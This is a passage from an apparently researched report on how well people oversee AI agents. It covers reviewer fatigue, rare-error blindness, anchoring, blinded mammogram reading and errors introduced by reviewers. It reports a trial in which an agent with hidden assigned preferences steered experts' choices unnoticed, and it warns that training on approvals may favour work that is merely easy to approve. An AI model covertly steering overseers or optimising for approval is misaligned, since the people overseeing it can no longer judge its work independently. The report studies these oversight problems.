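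Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". A good reviewer has to keep track of what the agent is doing, judge it critically and know the subject. Reviewers get little practice at these skills by watching a machine work, so they become less able to step in. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues add that the agents could get worse too. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour work that is easy to approve.

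They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that someone has to follow and authorise as it works. This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Their argument covers both a loss of attention during a session and a loss of skill over months or years. Anthropic's experiment supports the first, which a break might fix. Testing the second would require following the same reviewers for much longer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they saw how their first three programs had done. This is a little evidence against a quick decline. Practice with feedback seems to have helped, although some participants had started to suspect traps,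 and reviewers at work seldom learn what they missed.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to restore attention. In a second group in Yan's study, a model approved eight routine actions by itself and sent the other ten to the user, including all seven unnecessary ones. Although most of the actions they saw should have been refused, these users blocked only 53.9% of the unnecessary ones, compared with 59.6% for users who saw all 18 actions. A session of 18 actions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts over a full working day.

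People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, whereas half the images in a typical laboratory search task contain a target. After their test in the clinic, Evans and colleagues had six of the radiologists read the same 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a laboratory.

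| | Routine work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on normal mammograms | 20% | 27% |

Each of the 15 cancers missed in routine work was found by at least one of the six radiologists in the laboratory, and seven were found by all six. The usual explanation is that people who rarely see a target want stronger evidence before they report one, and stop searching sooner. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways, but Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should, if anything, have tried harder when they believed the patients were real.

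An agent that improves may therefore become harder to review. Suppose its error rate falls from 50% to 1% and its reviewers behave like these radiologists. The agent's errors would fall fiftyfold, but missed errors would fall only twentyfold, from 6% of outputs to 0.3%. The better agent would still be much safer, but its reviewers would catch a smaller share of its errors.

Planting more errors isn't an easy fix, because planting many can change the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports experiments that added fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more of the targets, but in one experiment false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%.

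Finally, even an attentive reviewer will miss a fault that the available evidence can't reveal. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched off the prompts or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, an instruction to run a setup script looks routine even if the script deletes files.

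A seeded test can help separate these causes. An organisation could plant similar errors early and late in a session, vary how common they are, or show some reviewers a command's effect as well as its text. If detection rises sharply when reviewers can see the effect, more breaks would probably be the wrong remedy.

### Whether seeded errors resemble real ones

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes much of the research on oversight for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial verification tasks. People in such studies may also behave unusually, though it is hard to say whether this raises or lowers detection. Pistillo and colleagues think seeded tests plausibly overstate detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. But one of Dissanayake's participants admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant.

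The choice of errors is a more serious problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 9 of 12 participants fixed the program that ignored refunds, but only 1 of 12 fixed a timetable program that merged two classes when one began as the other ended. The researchers hadn't expected such a large difference, which didn't show up in their pilot. A study with only the first kind of defect would have reported a detection rate of 75%, and one with only the second kind 8%. Estimates of how many real errors reviewers miss are just as sensitive to the choice of seeded errors. In the earlier example, reviewers found 60% of the seeded errors and 12 real ones. If real errors were as easy to find as seeded ones, reviewers missed 8. If they were only half as easy to find, there were 40 real errors and reviewers missed 28.

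The best reply is to use real errors in real work, as Evans and colleagues did when they had radiologists read actual patients' cancer cases among their normal ones. A company could collect its agents' past mistakes from incident reports, reversed actions and bugs, change the identifying details, and mix them in with new work. It could then report the detection rate for each kind of error, so that high rates on a few easy kinds wouldn't hide low rates on the others.

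This still leaves out errors that nobody has found, which are probably harder to detect than the ones in the collection. The closest substitute is an error that a reviewer approved and someone found only later, as with the mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as normal.

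## Independence: reviewing after seeing the first answer

In the experiments on detection, reviewers mostly saw the agent's answer before forming their own. A second doctor can instead examine a scan without knowing what the first doctor concluded. In an independent second opinion like this, the reviewer examines the evidence and commits to a conclusion before learning the first answer. Checking, by contrast, means starting from the first answer and deciding whether to accept it.

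Some procedures combine the two by having reviewers record their own answer before they see the other one, then letting them change it. Only the answer they recorded first is independent, although the final answer can look independent too.

### Why anchored reviewers agree more often

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which an answer someone has already heard shifts their own judgment towards it. In a review, anchoring makes the reviewer more likely to agree with the first answer, and it can do so without making them more accurate.

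Suppose two readers each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 100 wrong, with no tendency to miss the same ones. Now suppose the second reader instead copies the first reader's answer on a random half of the questions.

| | Second reader works alone | Second reader copies half |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 90 |
| First reader's errors that the second contradicts | 90 | 45 |
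| Errors that both make | 10 | 55 |

Agreement rises from 82% to 91%, but the second reader is right as often as before. Half of the useful disagreements disappear. If a third reader settled every disagreement perfectly, 10 errors would remain in the first case and 55 in the second.

Copying a better first reader makes a weak reader more accurate, but agreement can also rise without any gain in accuracy, even when the first answer is very good. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists reported 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI system. Half of the scans showed a severely narrowed heart valve, and the AI classified all of those correctly. With its help, the cardiologists agreed with one another more, but they didn't get better at diagnosing the condition.

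### Blinded and non-blinded mammogram reading

Breast screening provides the best evidence about people who review other people's answers. One programme in the south of the Netherlands switched every month between non-blinded reading and blinded reading, in which the second radiologist didn't know the first one's decision. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for 87,487 screens. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compares the two methods using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. About a third of these women had a blinded second reader.

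| Per 1,000 women screened | Dutch, blinded | Dutch, non-blinded | English, blinded | English, non-blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled for more tests | 33 | 28 | 39.6 | 41.6 |
| Cancers found | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| False alarms | 26 | 22 | 30.8 | 33.0 |
| **Share of all cancers found** | **83%** | **76%** | **82.4%** | **82.6%** |

The last row also includes cancers that screening missed but that were found within two years in the Netherlands or three years in England.

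Blinding increased recalls in the Netherlands and slightly reduced them in England, probably because the two programmes handled disagreements differently. The Dutch programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed, so each new disagreement meant another recall. The English centres used arbitration, which could dismiss a false alarm. But when a second reader copied a mistaken decision to recall, the case usually skipped arbitration because both readers agreed.

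The copying is visible in the English data. After the first reader had recalled a woman, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time and non-blinded ones 33.0%. Non-blinded readers would produce this gap if they copied about one recall decision in seven and judged the rest for themselves. When the first reader had seen nothing wrong, knowing this made almost no difference to how often the second reader disagreed. Readers may be more reluctant to overrule a colleague's suspicion of cancer than an all-clear.

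The English comparison is open to doubt because the centres mostly chose for themselves whether to blind the second reader. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), although they had no earlier decision to copy. At least part of the difference may therefore come from the centres. But in the six centres that used both methods, blinding was also associated with fewer recalls.

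The Dutch study offers a fairer comparison because it alternated between blinded and unblinded reading by month. The difference in the share of cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), but the difference in cancers found per 1,000 women could be (p = 0.14). If the figures are taken at face value, for every 1,000 women screened, blinded readers found 0.9 more cancers and recalled 4.4 more women, or about five extra recalls for each extra cancer.

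The Dutch researchers had a third radiologist settle the disagreements retrospectively. In Cooper and colleagues' summary, blinded reading with arbitration would have recalled 2.2% of women and found 76% of the cancers. Non-blinded reading without arbitration found the same share of cancers but recalled about 2.8% of women. The programme could therefore have used the extra independence either to find more cancers or to recall fewer women.

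### What blinding costs

Both methods use two radiologists, so most of the extra cost of blinding probably comes after the reading. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred*, counted the needle biopsies that followed the Dutch screens. For every 1,000 women screened, blinded reading led to about 8.5 biopsies in women without cancer, compared with 6.1 for non-blinded reading.

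The second reading itself is cheap. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) put the cost of a Dutch screening examination at €66 in 2014, of which less than a tenth went to radiologists. If both readers cost the same, the second adds at most about €3.30 per examination. Over the study's 99,013 screens, a blinded second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, so the second reading cost at most about €4,000 per extra cancer. This excludes the cost of tests for the 612 additional women the second reader recalled.

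### Deferring to a senior colleague

*Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 examinations at a Scottish screening service where the second reader starts out blinded but can choose to see the first reader's opinion and name. Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with first readers who were less experienced.

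This could be sensible deference, and pairs who agreed more didn't find fewer cancers. But the study had only 712 cancers across 81 pairs of readers, about nine per pair, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers also couldn't tell when a second reader had looked at the first reader's answer.

Agreement meant less work for the third reader, who would receive 36 fewer cases per 1,000 from a pair with a kappa of 0.8 than from a pair with a kappa of 0.4. A manager who looked only at the arbitration workload might therefore prefer readers who copied each other.

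### Automation bias in radiology

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, is a similar deference to a machine's answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a well-known experiment on radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

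| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it compares them with right suggestions instead of with no suggestion. Right suggestions presumably helped, and the mammograms with wrong ones may have been harder to read.

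If these rates applied to the last 40 mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% of them correctly and very experienced ones about 71%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they corrected too few of the wrong ones to make up for the right ones they rejected.

### Forming a view first

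One proposed remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this on 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy every ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

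Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound alone, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and forming a view first didn't help overall. In the last block, participants who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. It is weak evidence that forming a view first does harm, but any benefit in that block was probably small.

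Participants' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same throughout, and in the last three blocks it was higher than their accuracy after seeing it. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so anyone who had disagreed with it was right, and anyone who then switched to its answer gave up a correct answer of their own.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers were no less accurate. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when asked directly.

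A real system would rarely go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording. They can't say how much of the result came from this mismatch or from the fixed order of the blocks.

Judging first did seem to help in the Dutch screening study. The first answers there came from colleagues rather than an AI, but the two studies also handled disagreements differently. A Dutch radiologist's independent suspicion was enough to get a woman recalled, whatever the other radiologist thought. In the heart-sound trial, the person who disagreed with the AI also decided whether to keep their own answer. A hospital could preserve the benefit of judging first by locking the reviewer's own initial answer and sending any conflict with the AI to someone else. The trial didn't test this, but its results make it look more promising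 than only asking people to think first.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

A heart sound is normal or abnormal, but an agent's work often involves choices with more than one reasonable answer. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents a randomised trial of whether experts really make these choices when an agent does the rest of the work. The full paper is by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

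Fifty professionals experienced in estimating cause and effect from data spent about an hour working with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions involved:

| Decision | Two defensible options |
|---|---|
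| Measure of success | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in farms' levels, or comparing their changes over time |
| Farms covered | All members, or only enrolled farms |
| Weighting | By production, or every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll the programme out, or discontinue it |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned preference, and none guessed.

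They chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions, when chance would give 50%. The effect of the agent's preference is the difference between two probabilities:

influence = chance of choosing A when the agent favours A − chance of choosing A when the agent favours B

This is zero for someone who ignores the agent and 100 percentage points for someone who always copies it. If people follow the agent 86% of the time on either side, it is 86 − 14, or 72 points. The researchers had registered this measure and three others:

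| What the agent's preference affected | Effect | p |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of analytical option | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending against one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

The direct effect on the final recommendation is much smaller, at 17 points, and could be due to chance. It corresponds to following the agent about 58% of the time. But each participant made only one recommendation, so the trial had far less data on this than on the analytical decisions. A real effect of that size would still matter.

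The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the analysis that led to it. In a test the researchers hadn't planned, the assigned preferences on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation would probably have missed the source of most of the agent's influence.

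Forming an opinion first gave participants limited protection against the agent's influence. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). This figure can't be based on many cases, because in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

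### What the analysts said afterwards

When the researchers asked participants to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

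Repeating an argument doesn't prove that someone accepted it without thinking. A person who hears a good reason and agrees with it will naturally give it later, and when asked why they chose a method, they may not realize they should say who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

An organisation can't rely on reviewers' own accounts to find out how independent they were. Even without AI, people have trouble seeing how a first answer influences them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the asking prices of houses. Experienced estate agents anchored on the prices as heavily as students did, but the estate agents largely denied it, while the students admitted it.

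### Influence is not error

Both options in each decision were defensible, so the trial has no reference standard and 86% is not an error rate. If two methods are equally good, accepting the agent's choice saves time without making the result worse. But some of these choices involve priorities. Whether to count each farm equally or weight it by production depends partly on whose interests the cooperative should put first, and its members might expect a person to have thought about that.

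The trial may overstate an ordinary agent's influence. The researchers told its agent to take a side, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative. Participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. They worked on a single task with artificial data. The researchers also registered their plan after 17 people had started.

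Agents favor some options even when not instructed to. In one experiment, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Analysts working with that agent would therefore tend to make the same choices, even if they never spoke to each other.

Even a second analyst who has never seen the first one's report may not be independent, because both may have used the same agent. Among human researchers, different starting beliefs can produce different analyses. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams studied the same data on immigration and support for social policy, and their prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. The paper also reports that giving two coding agents an anti-immigration belief barely changed their average estimates. That could be good news about bias, but it also means that telling agents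 to hold different opinions may not produce independent analyses.

### Whether reviewers should always judge blind

The argument for blind review is that a reviewer who has already adopted the first answer won't disagree with it, and so can't correct it. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for screening centres that use arbitration. Earlier European screening guidelines recommended it too, but the current ones don't outside research. There are stronger reasons against using it for every agent.

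The most obvious obstacle to independent review is the work it takes. Dutch screening radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year, so a second reading takes little time. Agents do much longer tasks. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A reviewer who wanted to produce an independent version of the finished program would also have to make the 80% of "how" decisions left to the agent, and the organisation would lose most of the benefit of using one.

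A blind reviewer may also lose useful context. The agent may have found an old customer complaint or an error message that explains an odd-looking choice. In principle, an organisation can show reviewers this evidence and hide the agent's conclusion. That works well for a refund request, where the reviewer can read the customer's messages and decide whether to pay. But the agent chose what to look for, so seeing only the evidence it collected may still lead the reviewer to its answer. Review of permission prompts can't be blind, because the prompt shows the command the agent proposes to run.

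The hardest problem is that many tasks have no single correct answer. Two programmers working separately will write different correct programs, so differences between their versions are weak evidence of error. On more subjective work, a reviewer may even judge the same thing differently at different times. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, challenge the common assumption that scientists' ratings of research ideas are a fixed standard. If a reviewer's ratings change from month to month, a blind rating that differs from the agent's may depend on when it was given as much as on the idea.

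These objections apply less to making a few small judgments in advance than to redoing whole tasks blind. Before seeing the code, a reviewer could write down what a program should output for several inputs, which gives independent answers to questions that have a correct answer. An analyst could choose the measure of success before asking the agent. KIberblick recommends noting one's own preference first and then asking for the best argument against it. The coin-flip trial suggests that many people would still switch, but the note would let a colleague see the disagreement.

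An organisation could also measure the effect of anchoring by having some reviewers judge a random sample blind, without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose reviewers who see an agent's decisions on refund requests overturn 3% of them, while equally skilled reviewers who decide the same requests blind disagree with the agent on 12%. Seeing the agent's answer therefore removed three quarters of the disagreement. If the agent was right in most of the cases where only the blind reviewers disagreed with it, anchoring did little harm and may have prevented some mistakes. If the agent was wrong in most of them, the usual review is missing errors that similar reviewers could catch by deciding blind.

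## Introduced error: when review makes the outcome worse

Reviewers who judge independently disagree with an agent more often, and some of those disagreements will be mistakes. If the reviewer's decision is final, each mistake becomes an introduced error. These errors are easy to overlook. When an agent pays a fraudulent invoice, somebody eventually notices the missing money, but when a reviewer blocks a genuine invoice, the supplier's complaint will probably look like one about an ordinary late payment.

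### What counts as an introduced error

An error counts as introduced only if the output would have been correct without the review. The reviewer doesn't have to be the one who made the change. For example, a reviewer might ask an agent to rename a spreadsheet column, and the agent might break a formula while doing so. The request was reasonable, but the error still counts as introduced because the spreadsheet would have been correct if nobody had reviewed it.

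Delay is a harm of review, but it counts separately from introduced error unless timing is part of the task, as when a bid misses its deadline. A user who rejects a safe command and approves it ten minutes later has lost ten minutes, but the outcome is still right. A harmless edit, such as a reworded greeting, doesn't affect whether the output is right.

A change is harder to classify when the reviewer and the agent have different priorities. In *Arbitration of round masses* (2013), Wharton, Taylor and Cooke gave the same 36 mammograms to six pairs of readers who regularly arbitrated together at an English breast screening centre. The pairs' recall rates ranged from 39% to 81%, and all six agreed on only a third of the cases. They noticed different features and also gave different weight to factors such as the woman's age.

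Follow-up could show which of these women had cancer. But deciding how much suspicion justifies a recall is partly a matter of values, because a lower threshold means finding more cancers and also sending more healthy women for tests. If a reviewer and an agent use different thresholds, an organisation has to choose one before it can count the errors of either.

### Cancers that arbitration dismissed

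When breast-screening readers use arbitration to decide whom to recall, they correct an error if they dismiss a false alarm and introduce one if they dismiss a real cancer.

Researchers in three countries followed women whose flagged mammograms had been through this process. *Arbitration and Consensus in a National Breast Screening Program* (Shaw, Flanagan and colleagues, 2007) covers Ireland, *Independent Double Reading of Screening Mammograms in the Netherlands* (Duijm, Groenewoud and colleagues, 2004) covers the Netherlands, and *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers Norway.

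| | Ireland | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 617 | 89 | 19,780 |
| Cancers found among them | 72 | 20 | 3,024 |
| Women dismissed | 734 | 94 | 30,242 |
| Cancers found later among them | 9 | 3 | 394 |
| **False alarms removed per later cancer** | **81** | **30** | **76** |

The Norwegian numbers are so large partly because the two radiologists who read each mammogram there discuss it whenever either of them scores it 2 ("probably benign") or higher on a 5-point scale. The Dutch study counted only later cancers at the site of the original finding, while the Norwegian one counted any breast cancer.

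In all three countries, arbitration removed far more false alarms than cancers, so it greatly reduced the total number of errors. But that total doesn't measure how many unnecessary recalls are worth one earlier diagnosis.

The Norwegian figure of 394 probably overstates how many cancers were missed because of the discussions, since some would have appeared whether or not anyone had flagged the mammogram. Of the 394, 117 were interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. Interval cancers occurred in 0.39% of the dismissed women, compared with 0.17% of women whom neither radiologist had flagged. At the lower rate, the dismissed women would have had about 51 interval cancers, which leaves about 66 that the original flags might have detected.

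Recalling every flagged woman wouldn't have found all of those cancers either. Norway also recalled 148 women whose tests found nothing but who were diagnosed with breast cancer by the end of the next screening round. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) reports a similar result for a Swiss programme, where radiologists had discussed 26.1% of the interval cancers at the previous screening and investigated about half of these further without finding cancer.

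Screening is meant to find cancer early, so a late diagnosis is still an error, but the harm varies. The other 277 Norwegian cancers were found at the next screening, two years later. Their median size was 14 mm, about the same as the 13 mm for cancers found the first time. Interval cancers after a dismissal had a median size of 20 mm, although they may also have been growing faster.

### When the AI had been right

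In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with a Google AI system on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London screening centres. Pairs drawn from 22 human readers then arbitrated the cases that needed it. The researchers already knew which women had developed cancer over the following 39 months.

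The pairs overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled 93 flags on women who did have cancer, or one for every 25 false alarms removed. Ordinary screening had found 13 of these cancers and missed the other 80, of which 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening.

Arbitration therefore removed most of the AI's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, compared with 15.4% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%.

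Some of the 93 dismissals were reasonable. The AI marked suspicious areas with boxes, and in 36 of the 84 cases where the cancer's location was known, none of the boxes was in the right place. A reader who saw nothing suspicious inside those boxes had good reason to dismiss them, even though the AI was right that the woman had cancer. In 24 cases, though, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else, and the pair still dismissed it.

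Of the 352 cancers that ordinary screening had found, arbitration discarded about 24 when the second reader was the AI and about 26 when both readers were human, so the study isn't evidence that people are unusually bad at reviewing an AI. Overall, using the AI as the second reader was at least as accurate as using two human readers.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live trial in which an AI sent 1,345 cases for an additional human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 extra cancers. They dismissed the other 1,290 cases, more than half after looking at earlier mammograms. The researchers take the quick dismissals as a sign that the readers could assess the AI critically, but only follow-up can show how many of the 1,290 dismissals were correct.

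Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, provide a rare full count of what review did to each first reading. Four radiologists were second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader was either an AI or another radiologist. The second reader could see the first reader's marks and made the final decision. Tissue results or two years of follow-up showed who was right.

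| First reading | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer found | 303 | 13 |
| Cancer missed | 20 | 32 |
| Correctly cleared | 943 | 55 |
| False alarm | 193 | 201 |

The second readers corrected 213 errors and introduced 68, a net correction of 8.2% of the 1,760 readings. They removed 193 false alarms and added 55, which accounts for nearly all of the gain. They also found 20 cancers that the first reader had missed, but dismissed 13 that the first reader had found.

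The reviewers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. But their scepticism also seems to have done harm, because the AI had apparently flagged all 13 of the cancers they dismissed.

### Doctors and an AI's diagnosis

Google's AMIE is a medical chatbot that interviews patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called guardrailed AMIE in 60 simulated consultations with actors. The chatbot asked about symptoms without giving medical advice, then drafted a diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician could edit all of these before deciding whether to send the message.

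The overseeing physicians also reviewed drafts by human clinicians, without knowing who had written each one. Other physicians, who had the correct answer for each scenario, judged the drafts before and after editing.

The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in 20, so the evidence of harm is fairly weak, and the evidence of benefit is even weaker. The overseers improved weaker drafts more often. They improved the diagnosis in 20% of scenarios when an early-career physician had written the draft and in about 17% when a nurse practitioner or physician assistant had.

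Some of the 13 may have been differences of taste. The overseers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and the judges may have valued those reasons. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have had different uses for the notes in mind, such as billing or explaining things to the patient. The edits still had some value, because the overseers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or recalled incorrectly.

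*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) studied 461 real visits to an online urgent care clinic. Patients first answered an AI system's questions by chat, and the AI recommended a diagnosis, tests and treatment. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decisions. At least two of four experienced physicians rated the AI's and the treating physician's recommendations as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. The table counts optimal and reasonable ratings as acceptable.

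| | Physician acceptable | Physician not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acceptable** | 71% | 15% |
| **AI not acceptable** | 8% | 5% |

If we count the physicians as reviewers of the AI's work, they corrected errors in 8% of visits and introduced them in 15%. But they had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody recorded whether they did, so some may never have seen the advice they appear to have overruled. The study is therefore closer to a comparison of two separate opinions than a test of review. If the physicians had all read the advice, they might have avoided some of their mistakes.

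The raters also knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the rating. The physicians' most common failings were at least fairly concrete ones, such as not ordering a urine test for a patient with repeated infections, or prescribing antibiotics for a virus.

### Editing an agent's plan

Reviewing an agent's plan can also introduce errors before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Depending on their group, participants could edit the agent's plan, supervise its actions, do both or do neither. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and compared the agent's actions with a correct sequence.

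Participants' involvement helped repair flawed plans and fix execution errors, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. A plan that starts with full marks can't score higher, so people who edit enough good plans will almost certainly make some worse.

Users could easily make a plan worse by accident because the agent turned each main step into exactly one action. A user who combined two steps to tidy up the plan could cause the agent to skip one of them, even though the new plan would look fine to a person. Participants had a tutorial about this, but people who use agents at work may know much less about how the agent will interpret their edits.

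Three of the six plans were correct at the start and three were flawed. The flawed plans were all for the tasks that people had rated as riskier, so any difference in how participants treated correct and flawed plans may partly reflect extra caution about money. The agent also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than the models in current agents. Current agents would presumably produce fewer flawed plans for users to repair.

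### Judges and a bail algorithm

Bail judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, sometimes with a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts misconduct. Their decisions are hard to score because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed statistical methods to address this problem and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

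This is stronger evidence of introduced error than the urgent care study, because it covers decisions where the judge departed from the recommendation. But it measures only some of what a judge might care about. A judge who releases a risky defendant so the defendant can keep a job may be making a defensible choice, even if it lowers the judge's accuracy at predicting misconduct.

Although the average doesn't show it, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it.

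### Why reviewers introduce errors

The simplest explanation is that the reviewer is less accurate than the agent but overrules it anyway. This may have happened with AMIE. An automated rater judged AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers were more experienced than those physicians, but they may have had little to add to AMIE's diagnoses.

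Reviewers may also count more things as faults when serious faults become rare. A reviewer who used to look for wrong diagnoses might start objecting to wordy explanations. The AMIE study is consistent with this, though it wasn't designed to test it. Overseers saw a clinically significant reason to edit the treatment plan in 50% of AMIE's notes, not much less than the 60% and 58.3% for the two groups of human clinicians, even though the judges rated AMIE's plans higher.

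In other cases, the reviewer can't see why the agent is right. Warren and colleagues' AI drew boxes on mammograms without explanations or confidence levels. Readers were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases where they wrongly overruled it, compared with 48% of all cases they arbitrated with the AI.

More context doesn't always help, either. Earlier mammograms were available for 75.3% of those 93 cases, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrated cases that involved the AI. Warren and colleagues suggest that readers may have seen no change since the last screening and concluded that the AI was wrong. An unchanged mammogram is usually a good sign, so the same habit probably also helped readers remove many of the false alarms.

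Reviewers may change things to show that they have done their job. A reviewer who approves everything can look idle, and if something goes wrong, "I tightened the wording and asked for another test" may be easier to defend than "I thought it was fine". Vedadi and colleagues told their overseers to act as if they would be responsible for the patient. That instruction is realistic but may have encouraged unnecessary edits.

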